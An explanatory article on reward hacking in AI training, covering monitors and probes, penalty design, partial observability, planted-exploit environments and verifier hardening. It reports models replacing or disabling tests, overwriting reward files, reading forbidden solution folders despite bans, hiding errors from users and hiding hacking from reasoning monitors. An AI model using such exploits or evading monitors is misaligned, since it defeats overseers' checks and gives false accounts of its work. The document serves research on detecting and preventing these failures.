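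A monitor's accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to how well it would work. Two judges, Qwen3 235B and the more capable GLM 5.1, scored 86% and 85% on the initial benchmark, but after training, the model supervised by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, while the one supervised by Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. A probe trained on hacks from earlier runs in the same environment also suppressed hacking effectively, but building one requires first letting the model hack in some runs.

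Monitors that read a model's reasoning have a similar weakness. Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, which found that penalising suspect reasoning can hide hacking without ending it.

### Penalties that were too light or too heavy

If the probe's penalty was too small, the obvious remedy was to raise it. By the same calculation, a penalty of 6 reduces the average reward for a hack to 0.44 and leaves an honest attempt with 0.97. Wong and colleagues tried penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for passing the tests. They also varied how readily the monitor raised a flag, and compared a fixed penalty per flag with a graded one proportional to the monitor's suspicion score.

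When the penalty was small or the monitor flagged few attempts, the model learned to hack openly despite occasional deductions. Heavier and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better.

Under the heaviest graded penalty, the model stopped producing correct solutions altogether in 40% of runs. A graded penalty reduces the reward for almost every attempt, including honest ones. At double weight, the average deduction was close to the whole reward for solving a problem.

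GRPO then made things worse by reinforcing failed attempts that avoided a penalty, as in the earlier example with four attempts. In one run the researchers describe, nearly all the flags were false positives. After about 250 training steps, correctness and penalties both fell to zero, and the model earned only the 0.5 reward for code that compiled. In such runs, the model typically wrote a short, valid program without attempting the problem.

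Wong and colleagues count degeneration as a way of hacking the monitor. It is also a clear case of a lost benefit, because the model gave up problem-solving to avoid mistaken penalties, much as the robot gave up emptying its bin. Degeneration occurred in only 12 of the paper's 670 training runs, and two of those 12 used a different reward scheme.

Flags were misleading even in a run that looked like a success. The model never hacked, but a probe set to flag attempts readily began by flagging about 60% of them. By the end it flagged almost none. The probe had become more accurate on those attempts, but when the researchers tested it on known hacks, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%. A designer who saw only the flags could miss that decline. If the model had discovered the exploit later, the probe would probably have missed about half the hacks.

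### Leaving flagged attempts out of training

Instead of penalizing flagged attempts, screening leaves them out of both the group average and the update, so the model learns nothing from a flagged hack. If the monitor flags an honest attempt by mistake, that attempt is wasted, but training doesn't push the model away from it, as a penalty would.

Screening can fail even when the monitor makes no mistakes. When Wong and colleagues screened attempts in the coding environment using the correct label for each one, hacking still broke out in four of ten seeds.

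The explanation is their definition of a hack. An attempt counted as one only if it replaced the test function, passed its own version and failed the real tests. Some attempts replaced the test function but also solved the problem, so screening left them in. They earned the full reward, and training reinforced everything in them, including replacing the tests. Attempts that replaced the test function but failed their own version also stayed in. The model therefore kept practising most of the exploit, and nothing in its training discouraged the rest.

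A penalty has an advantage here because it pushes the model away from the behaviour in a hack, whereas screening only removes the reinforcement a full hack would have received. Designers who use screening can compensate with a monitor that flags too much, so that it also catches partial versions of the exploit.

With realistic monitors, screening prevented the loss of accuracy that penalties caused in probes, although some runs still hacked. Screening brought no benefit with judges, and Wong and colleagues recommend it only for probes.

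### Why easier problems reduced hacking

Using an easier mix of coding problems reduced reward hacking even without a monitor. The model initially solved 20% of the standard problems. Wong and colleagues made two easier sets of the same size, on which it initially solved 38% and 49%. Without a monitor, all runs on the standard set ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest set, where hacking also began about 70 training steps later. Runs with a monitor improved too.

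The way GRPO scales rewards may explain this. Suppose one of 16 attempts at a problem hacks the tests. If the other 15 fail, the hack's reward is 3.87 standard deviations above the group's average. If seven of the others solve the problem honestly, the hack's reward is only 1 standard deviation above the average, and training reinforces each honest solution as strongly as the hack. The hack therefore has almost four times as much influence on training when the model can't solve the problem honestly.

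To test whether easier problems only delayed the hacking, the researchers doubled the training runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps. Hacking and performance barely changed. Even among the runs that did hack, models trained on easier problems scored about 4 percentage points higher on the same test problems after training.

Easier problems are only a partial remedy. Six in ten runs on the easiest set still hacked, and developers often use reinforcement learning to get a model to solve problems it currently can't. Mixing in easier problems makes honest success more common early on, but an exploit still earns the most reward on the difficult ones.

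### The improved designs

Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned to the medical and biography environments. They made the monitors flag more readily, replaced some hard tasks with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and paired the probes with screening instead of a penalty. The table gives the change in the rate of reward hacking compared with training without a monitor.

| Environment and monitor | Original design | Improved design |
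|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | Down 22.4 percentage points |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

Both improved medical designs brought hacking down to the rate of a model trained without the loophole. The probe reduced medical performance by 1.2 points, and the judge didn't affect it. The medical probe worked even though it flagged 48% of legitimate answers along with 75% of hacks in the researchers' benchmark. A penalty with the same false positive rate would have punished almost half of the model's legitimate answers, whereas screening only excluded them.

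The probe for biographies remained weak because it recognised only about 30% of the hacks that appeared in training, compared with 68% on its benchmark. Easier tasks and screening made its results slightly worse. The judge completely suppressed what the researchers count as hacking, a very detailed biography with an accuracy below 0.20, but only part of the intended improvement came back. On average, the reference text supported only 32% of the claims in a biography, compared with 49% when detail didn't count double.

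Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance. The medical judge came closest, but it only reduced the model's agreement with wrong suggestions to the rate it would have had without the loophole. That rate was above zero because the model already agreed with some wrong suggestions before training. The evidence comes from one small model and three loopholes that the researchers understood in advance. Larger models may behave differently, and designers of real training environments often don't know which exploit to look for. The researchers therefore regard better monitors as a complement to careful environment design, not a substitute for it.

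## Observing the state better

Wong and colleagues improved some monitors by making them flag more readily or by using a more capable judge, but no monitor can act on information it never receives. Designers can therefore also change what there is to observe. The evaluator (a program, another AI model or a person) must observe enough to score an attempt correctly, and the agent (the system in training) must observe enough to tell where an action is acceptable. If either lacks that information, there may be no penalty size that works.

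### What the evaluator observes

A scale that detects only that the cleaning robot's bin has become lighter has the same flaw as the earlier sensor that detected each emptying. It gives the same reading whether the robot empties the bin into the chute or onto the floor, so a penalty below 10 stops neither action and one above 10 stops both.

A location sensor separates the two actions. The designers can subtract L for each tip onto the floor and nothing for using the chute. A robot that cleans the house properly, but along the way tips k loads onto the floor and collects them again, then earns:

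30 + k(10 − L)

The day has room for seven of these extra loads. If L is 9, all seven are worthwhile and raise the reward to 37. If L is 11, each one lowers the reward by 1, so the robot does best by cleaning the house once and keeping its reward of 30. With the scale, the same penalty of 11 stopped the robot from cleaning.

### A robot arm that only appeared to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot arm whose human evaluators had this problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training method in detail. People watch pairs of one- to two-second video clips and choose the clip that better fits the goal. A neural network learns to predict their choices and then supplies the reward for everything the agent does, including the more than 99% of its behaviour that nobody watches.

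A robot arm that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the screen. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to the single viewpoint, from which people couldn't judge depth. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene as depth cues and reports that this addressed the problem, but doesn't give success rates.

A penalty for fake grasps would have depended on the same people watching the same image. If they couldn't tell a fake grasp from a real one, they would have penalised both or neither. The white lines gave them a way to tell the two apart.

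Christiano and colleagues found the same limit in their other simulated robot tasks. The standard versions of those tasks subtract reward for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. The team removed that penalty because viewers can't see torques in a video, so human choices between clips could not have taught it.

### Why a partial view rewards appearances

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved that failures of this kind follow from the evaluator's partial view. In their model, a person compares attempts without observing everything that happened. The person forms a belief about the rest and prefers the attempt that seems better on average under that belief. Each attempt therefore has a true return, which is its total value to someone who knows what happened, and an apparent return, which is the person's estimate. The two are related by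 a simple identity:

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

Training on the person's choices maximises the apparent return. If the resulting policy has a higher apparent return but a lower true return than the best policy, the two error terms must account for the difference. The person must either overestimate this policy more than the best one or underestimate it less.

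Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation". They call the decrease in underestimation "overjustification", because the agent gives up real value to make its work look as good as it is. They prove that at least one of the two occurs whenever the policies differ in this way, provided that the same state always produces the same observation.

In one paper's main example, an agent installs software and the user reads a log. The agent can divert error messages away from the log. If the log contains no message about a package, the user can't tell whether the agent skipped the package or hid a failed installation.

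Some invented numbers show what this does to a penalty. Suppose the user values a skipped installation at 0, a visible failure at −5 and a concealed failure at −5 − L, where L is the penalty for concealment. If the user assigns a probability p to concealment on finding nothing in the log, that log appears to be worth −p(5 + L). Showing the error scores better than hiding it only if:

L > 5(1 − p) / p

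If the user thinks there is a 50% chance of concealment, L has to be above 5. At 10%, L has to be above 45, and if the user never suspects concealment, no penalty is enough. The user's suspicion limits how well the penalty works, much as a monitor's recall does. In simulations with their own parameter values, Lang and colleagues found that the agent switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the combinations of penalty and suspicion their theory predicted.

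Making evaluators more suspicious also causes problems. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and the user would rather not read a long log. If the user tends to interpret silence as a skipped installation, the agent learns to produce the log anyway, which is called overjustification. In both examples, a single reliable line stating whether each installation succeeded would remove the ambiguity, so the designers wouldn't have to adjust how suspicious evaluators are.

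When evaluators can't observe more, designers can try to correct for what the evaluators miss. Lang and colleagues trained a reward model that took into account what a simulated evaluator believed after each observation. This model led to the best policy in three of four test cases, while the ordinary method did so in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the evaluator's choices didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer.

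More choices wouldn't have helped, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent diverted the error messages. Designers can infer only the average value of those two outcomes from the choices. The correction also requires designers to know what evaluators believe, which was easy in the simulation because the researchers had set those beliefs.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes that people use agents they have already trained to help evaluate the next one, which can then take on tasks too complex for people to judge alone. The proposal assumes that evaluating an outcome is usually easier than producing it. In the installation example, evaluation is easier only if somebody can find out whether the software works. A helper that read the same incomplete log as the user would have no more information than the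 user.

### When two situations look the same to the agent

Even a perfect evaluator doesn't solve the problem if the agent can't tell what it is being penalized for. Suppose the location sensor works, but the robot's camera can't distinguish the chute's black lid from a black rug. If the robot chooses its actions from the current image alone, it has to treat the lid and the rug the same way.

If half the black squares the robot reaches are rugs, emptying its bin on a black square gives an average reward of 10 − L/2, where L is the penalty. The robot therefore empties its bin on rugs and lids alike if the penalty is below 20, and avoids both and stops with a full bin if it is above 20. No penalty gets the house clean, even though the designers' sensor is always right.

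*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows how much reward an agent can lose through such confusion. In its example, two situations look identical, and the agent can take action A or B in each. In one situation, A earns a reward and moves the agent to the other situation, while B loses the same amount and leaves the agent where it is. In the other situation, the effects of A and B are reversed.

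The table gives the total reward if each right action earns 1, each wrong one loses 1, and every step counts for 90% as much as the step before.

| What the agent uses | Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|---:|
| The actual situation | Takes the right action every time | 10 |
| The current observation | Always takes the same action | −8 at best |
| The current observation and chance | Picks A or B with equal probability | 0 on average |
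| Its own previous action | Alternates between A and B | 8 at worst |

Raising the penalty for a wrong action from 1 to 10 lowers the total for always taking the same action to −89 and the total for choosing at random to −45. An agent that knows its situation still earns 10. The larger penalty gives the agent no information about which action is wrong. Unlike the cleaning robot, this agent can't avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

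As the last row shows, memory can replace a missing observation. A robot that remembers passing through the kitchen might work out that the black square ahead is the chute. But Singh and colleagues point out that methods for reconstructing the situation from past observations usually rely on strong assumptions about the environment and can need a lot of data, so painting the lid yellow would be simpler.

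For a penalty to work, the agent needs to distinguish the situations in which the designers want different actions, but the designers don't have to remove every other ambiguity. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, policies without memory perform fairly well in many partially observed environments.

### Environments that record a planted exploit

Evaluators often have to infer from an agent's behaviour whether it cheated. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid this by planting exploits in an existing environment. They wrap the environment in software that every action passes through. Since the designers know which actions use a planted exploit, the software can record each use without asking a person or another model to judge.

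The researchers applied this to a collection of text-based games and gave the agents access to a simulated file system. They planted four exploits:

- a hidden file containing the solution
- a bug in the game's rules, such as a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that accepts a larger disk on top of a smaller one
- a file revealing the opponent's instructions
- a file through which the agent could insert text into the opponent's instructions

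The study tested 12 language models on 21 games. Each model played five runs of three games in each environment, and a run counted as hacking if the model used a planted exploit at least once. Average hacking rates across the four exploits ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The planted bugs had the highest average rate, 34.8%, and editing the opponent's instructions had the lowest, 3.8%. A model's rate on one exploit poorly predicted its rate on another. For example, GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but edited them in only 5.7%.

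Most models hacked more on harder versions of three puzzles, which fits the finding by Wong and colleagues that easier problems reduce hacking in training. In another test, models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. Models often played several games before using the hidden solution, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 programming and command-line tasks. They put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder called "admin" and installed file watchers that recorded every access. They also varied what they told the agent, from nothing to an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table shows the share of runs in which each model accessed the planted files.

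| Model | No warning | Possible vulnerability | Possible information leak | Ban on solution and test files | Ban on reading the folder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

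More specific information greatly reduced hacking in four of the five models, perhaps partly because the agents couldn't otherwise tell that the folder was off limits. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni describe a note in the folder as a sign to stay out, but the text they print explains only what the files are for. Without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests on one task, told the user it had, and offered to redo the work without them. That looks more like uncertainty about the rules than concealment.

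Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro still accessed the files in 16.3% of runs after an explicit ban on reading the folder. In one run with the same ban, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the ban prohibited reading the files but perhaps not running them. Each warning also combined information with an instruction, so the experiment can't separate their effects. And the experiment tested finished models, so it doesn't show what the same information would do during training.

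The researchers consider the vague warning about a possible vulnerability the most realistic condition, because designers usually don't know which exploit to warn about. All five models still hacked when given this warning.

Every flag corresponds to a real access to a planted file, but the watchers miss any exploit that doesn't involve those files, so the measured rates are lower bounds. The rates are also a poor guide to other kinds of cheating. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task and a model can pass only by cheating, the four models the researchers compared cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking, the same models cheated on at most 2%. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four in the table's no-warning setting but the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

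An access isn't always an attempt to cheat. With the vague warning, half of the first recorded accesses came in the first quarter of a run, when an agent might just be looking through its files. Roth, Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a planted bug by accident. But they see repeated use, and reasoning in which models acknowledge the rules before breaking them, as evidence that many of the hacks are deliberate.

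A penalty based on these records would catch every use of the planted exploits and miss all others, so training could shift hacking to exploits that nobody had planted. The records may be more useful for testing other monitors. Designers could plant an exploit, count how often a model uses it, and directly measure their usual monitor's recall on that exploit as the share of those uses it flags.

### Observations that go unused or backfire

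Recording an exploit doesn't discourage it. If the location sensor only writes to a log, recycling dirt still earns the cleaning robot 100 and honest cleaning still earns 30. The hack-verifiable games likewise keep their original reward, so a model that wins with the hidden solution scores as well as one that wins honestly. The record affects training once designers use it to change the score, exclude the attempt or repair the environment.

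Giving the agent more information does not by itself change its incentives. A robot that can now tell the chute from the rug will still tip dirt onto the rug if nothing makes that less rewarding. Extra information can even help the agent cheat. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play the video game Doom in a neural network's simulation. The agent had access to the simulation's internal memory and found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing. This strategy exploited errors in the simulation and would have failed in the real game.

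More detailed measurements don't necessarily improve scoring. A developer named Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens it hadn't seen before. The agent stayed in the first town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing slightly different images. Whidden fixed this by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new, which made the measurement less sensitive.

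An agent can also exploit a sensor that feeds into its reward. If the location sensor accepts any spot within a metre of the chute, the robot can tip its dirt onto the carpet beside the chute, collect it again and earn 100 without a penalty. Agents can also tamper with a sensor directly, as in experiments with MONA, a training method that removes the reward for long-term schemes.

Dharna and colleagues recount a physical example from 2002, in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic circuit that would generate a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. The scoring program sampled the circuit's output for two milliseconds at a time. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying nearby computers' signals, which happened to be stable enough over two milliseconds. The researchers discovered this when they saw on an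 oscilloscope that the output's frequency fluctuated rapidly.

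## Stricter acceptance criteria

When designers observe an exploit, they can tighten the acceptance criterion so that attempts relying on it no longer count as successes. These attempts receive the same reward as any other failed attempt, usually 0, with no extra penalty.

For example, if a language model rewrites its tests, the designers run their own copy instead, and the model earns 0 unless it has repaired the program. Under a penalty, the rewritten tests would still count as a pass.

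The earlier one-step model can compare the two remedies. Let a be the probability that an exploit still passes the stricter criterion, and b the probability that the criterion rejects a correct solution. The exploit is then worth aR and an honest attempt is worth s(1 − b)R, so honesty is the better choice when:

s(1 − b) > a

Neither value can fall below zero, so the verifier's mistakes never make giving up better than honest work, as they can under a large penalty. But designers can't make up for missed exploits with a larger deduction. Suppose the criterion lets through 20% of exploits and rejects 5% of correct solutions, much like the monitor in the earlier example. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, they are worth 0.19 and the exploit is worth 0.20, so cheating is still slightly better. A penalty between 1.07 and 4 would have made honesty the best choice. If honest attempts succeed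 only 5% of the time, the criterion has to stop more than 95% of exploits to make honest work better than cheating. Stricter criteria therefore work best when designers can make an exploit impossible rather than having to detect it.

### Paying the robot for a clean floor

Suppose that instead of counting dirt, the designers inspect the house at the end of the day and give the robot a reward of 30 if the floor is clean and 0 if it isn't. A robot that cleans as intended earns 30. A robot that recycles one load all day leaves 20 units of dirt on the floor and earns 0. A robot that stops with a full bin or spends the day emptying plant pots also earns 0.

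The reward for passing inspection has to be a fixed amount. If the designers set it to the dirt counter's total instead, the robot could recycle seven loads, clean the house with the remaining three and receive 100 for the same clean floor. The inspection also has to include the space under the rug, or the robot can sweep the dirt there.

The drawback is that the robot learns less from its failures. A robot that removes 29 units now earns no more than one that never moves. If an untrained robot leaves the floor clean on one day in 20, 81% of GRPO groups of four contain no success, and the robot learns nothing from those groups. With 16 attempts per group, the share falls to 44%, but it is 85% if the robot succeeds on one day in 100. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two large language models trained with GRPO, describes a filter that discards groups in which every attempt passes or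 every attempt fails.

Success is even rarer when an agent must meet many requirements at once. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested coding agents on 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which the agent builds on its own earlier code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed a whole chain in 18.5% of runs. The benchmark scores each step separately, even after an earlier step has failed. Designers could do the same in training, keeping each criterion strict but applying it to smaller pieces of work.

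### How designers close off exploits

Many exploits work because the agent and the verifier share a workspace. Designers can copy the finished work into a clean environment and score it there. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automate this step in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They run a reference solution, record which files it changes, and use that record to decide which files to copy. The choice of files matters because copying too many can carry an exploit into the clean environment. In one programming task, the first version copied the agent's whole project folder, including test files that the agent could have replaced.

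Even with a separate workspace, the agent's program may be able to interfere with its own scoring when the verifier runs it. When Zeng, Liu and Lin attacked early versions of their own verifiers, a background process overwrote the reward file, and a planted file made every test appear to pass. Their final verifiers rebuild the program from its source code and run it under a restricted account that can't read the expected answers or write the score. If fewer tests run than expected, the step earns 0, so an agent can't pass by stopping the tests.

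Agents can also tailor their work to the tests they know about. Hidden tests with different inputs prevent this. In one of the attacks by Zeng, Liu and Lin, an encryption program stored its answers and returned them when an input was repeated. This made it appear 194 times faster than the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The researchers now change the inputs on every timed run.

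Boundary tests cover unusual cases that a superficial solution might miss. *SWE-ABS* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects. The original test for one password function used only text input. Twenty-five proposed fixes passed it but failed on other types of input.

Another technique is to require several conditions at once. In the optimisation tasks of Zeng, Liu and Lin, the reward is 1 if the program's output is correct and the program runs faster than the reference solution, and 0 otherwise. A fast program that gives wrong answers earns nothing. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a similar rule for tasks in which an agent must reproduce a known software fault. Complex programs can crash in dozens of ways, so a crash counts only if both its type and its location match the original report.

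None of these conditions stops an agent from copying an official fix, because the copy is a correct solution, so designers have to remove the leaked fix. Xiaomi deletes build logs, leftover patches and every later version in the project's history, and it cuts off network access so that the agent can't download a newer release.

### Using models to find and repair weaknesses

Designers rarely think of every exploit. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal et al., 2026) uses three AI agents to find and block exploits. The hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task, and the fixer edits the verifier to block any exploit the hacker finds. The solver then attempts the task honestly, and the edit is kept only if the solver still passes. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in one round or the round limit is reached.

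The hacker can read the verifier's code, although the agents that the verifier will later score can't. This access helps a weaker model find exploits that a stronger one might discover without the code. Fixers also share their repairs across tasks that use the same scoring program.

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the result against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, the stronger model's attacks succeeded 76% of the time before hardening and 0% afterwards. The success rate of attacks based on publicly reported exploits fell from 62% to 0%. The researchers measured this on one task, but all the KernelBench tasks they hardened use the same verifier. On 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, the success rate of the stronger model's attacks fell from 39% to 17%, and that of attacks based on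 known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%.

Stricter criteria also lowered the share of honest attempts that passed on Terminal Bench, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the fixer added a check that blocked fake results but also rejected solutions that used a different, reasonable formula.

The KernelBench run had a worse result, with the final verifier rejecting every honest attempt as well as every attack. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a single reference solution. It didn't use the standard method of submitting custom code, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking that method. After the researchers had a model relax the excessive checks, 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts passed and the attacks still failed.

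Some tasks have no adequate verifier. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. To detect the difference, the designers would have to change what the verifier can observe.

### Weaker models against stronger agents

Zeng and colleagues combined this loop with a separate scoring workspace and added two checks on each repair. A reviewer rejects edits that change what the task requires, and the new verifier has to accept a collection of known correct solutions. A fresh solver attempts the task only after the repair passes both checks.

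GPT-5.6 Luna hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and three stronger models were used to test them. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded before and after hardening. In the last column, the attacking model could read the verifier's code.

| Model | Honest attempts | Attacks without help | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% → 92.5% | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% |
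| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% → 91.2% | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% → 79.1% | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% |

The stricter criteria hardly affected honest work, but an agent that knows how the verifier works can still often fool it. The separate workspace alone reduced the success rate of Opus 5's unaided attacks to 30.1%, but attacks made with access to the verifier's code still succeeded 96.1% of the time. The workspace kept the agent from tampering with the verifier but not from producing output that the verifier wrongly accepted as a solution.

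Repeated repairs worked better than a single one. Zeng and colleagues also had the fixer respond to up to 15 successful attacks per task at once. Even without the checks that protect honest solutions, this single repair left Opus 5 succeeding in 72.5% of attacks with the code, compared with 63.1% for the loop. In the programming task mentioned earlier, each new attack became visible only after the fixer had blocked the previous one. The hacker first replaced the tests, then disabled the function that compared answers, and later made the program exit before the tests had finished.

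Hardening stopped all of Opus 5's unaided attacks on KernelBench, but on SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, it only reduced their success rate from 90.1% to 35.1%. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts on SETA also fell, from 92.5% to 84.5%, so the checks didn't protect legitimate work equally well in every environment.

The experiment included only tasks that the weaker model could solve, so it doesn't show how often hardened verifiers reject correct solutions to harder problems, which have fewer known solutions to test the verifiers with. The attackers were also told to cheat and had only three tries at each task, while reinforcement learning allows many more tries and reinforces any that succeed. At least one of Opus 5's three unaided attacks still worked on 17.6% of the Terminal Bench tasks after hardening, so a model could still find many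 exploits during training. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of hardening on reinforcement learning to future work.

### Hardening combined with corrections during training

Two developers have described what happened when they trained models in hardened environments. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, covers training on software repairs. The team removed later versions from each project's history and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it. It then examined which shortcuts its model still took and how often those attempts passed.

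The model passed 60.0% of attempts overall, but only 41.5% of those in which it tampered with the scoring program. The Qwen Team considers this a sign that hardening had reduced the benefit of tampering, although the model may also have tampered mainly when it was stuck on a hard task. The model passed 72.3% of the attempts in which it retrieved an existing solution. These made up only 4.3% of all attempts, but training would favour them.

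The Qwen Team concluded that hardening the initial environment couldn't eliminate such searches, because they depend on the model's actions. The team added a monitor that checks the model's commands, network requests and edits, and penalises the parts of an attempt that match a known shortcut. The table gives averages across three versions of SWE-bench.

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
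|---|---:|---:|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 percentage points, so a designer who looked only at test results would have thought the penalty made the model worse. The improvement in the first row is much larger than this drop. But the monitor that guided training also produced these measurements, so any shortcut it missed counts as a clean pass. The result supports adding a targeted penalty after hardening, but it doesn't rule out displacement.

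*MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi dealt with the remaining exploits without subtracting a penalty from the reward. First, an agent searched the prepared environments for weaknesses. Xiaomi repaired them and repeated the search until the agent could no longer exploit any environment. During training, another AI model inspected attempts at programming tasks. If it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked answer, it set the reward to 0, the same as for an honest failure, before GRPO calculated the group's average.

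Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the training of both models. That figure leaves out any hacks the inspecting model missed. Because Xiaomi used several measures at once, the figure also doesn't show how much each one contributed. Xiaomi also kept repairing environments during training, because hardening them beforehand stops only known exploits.

### When strict criteria reject correct work

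A criterion that excludes more exploits can also exclude more correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified shows that this can be a serious problem even after careful screening. Its 500 problems came from a larger set that software engineers had reviewed, partly to remove those with unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on an audit of 138 problems that the o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

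At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, or descriptions so incomplete that passing was extremely difficult:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault, while the tests covered three.
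- Another 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI chose problems that a model had struggled with, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

Unfair tests can also reward the exploit that designers want to prevent. If a test requires a function name that the problem doesn't mention, a model is unlikely to guess it unless it has read the official fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled an unmentioned setting from the software's release notes. In training, such a problem would give every honest attempt 0 and reward only the attempts that had obtained the answer.

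OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew its endorsement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that an automated audit judged 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, and human reviewers put the figure at 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revision that repaired some tasks and discarded others, leaving 642.

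Designers can often fix an unfair test by changing the task description. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), an audit of the SWE-Gym training tasks, added missing requirements to the descriptions without revealing the solutions. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed all its checks, and it removed the tasks it couldn't repair. Zeng, Liu and Lin tried to avoid the problem by basing the instructions and tests on the same published specification wherever possible.

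Removing flawed tasks can improve training. The Qwen Team found that tasks its model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or mismatched tests. *The Verification Horizon* reports that excluding tasks from training when an AI judge considered them flawed improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third. Designers who assume that unsolved tasks are just difficult may therefore keep those with the least reliable rewards.

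### Measuring both kinds of error

A benchmark can wrongly reject some solutions and wrongly accept others. *SWE-ABS* applied stronger tests to 11,041 solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and the tests rejected 19.8% of them. Some of those rejections could be mistaken, so a lower pass rate alone doesn't prove that a verifier has improved. Neither error rate is enough to judge a verifier by itself, since rejecting every solution eliminates wrongful acceptances and accepting every solution eliminates wrongful rejections.

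To measure both errors, designers need attempts whose correctness they have established separately from the verifier. The wrongful acceptance rate is the share of incorrect attempts that pass, and the wrongful rejection rate is the share of correct attempts that fail. Xiaomi's audit checks for both errors in the same sample, which contains four attempts by an agent at each task. An auditing agent decides what a correct solution requires, then judges each attempt and compares its judgement with the verifier's. If the verifier passed an attempt that the auditing agent considers incorrect, this suggests that tests are missing, while failing an attempt it considers correct suggests that some tests are excessive.

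Auditors can also be wrong, so *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* requires them to demonstrate every error they report. To show that a test is too strict, they must produce a working solution that the test rejects. To show that it is too lenient, they must find an input on which an accepted solution fails. AI models still judge whether an alternative solution is reasonable.

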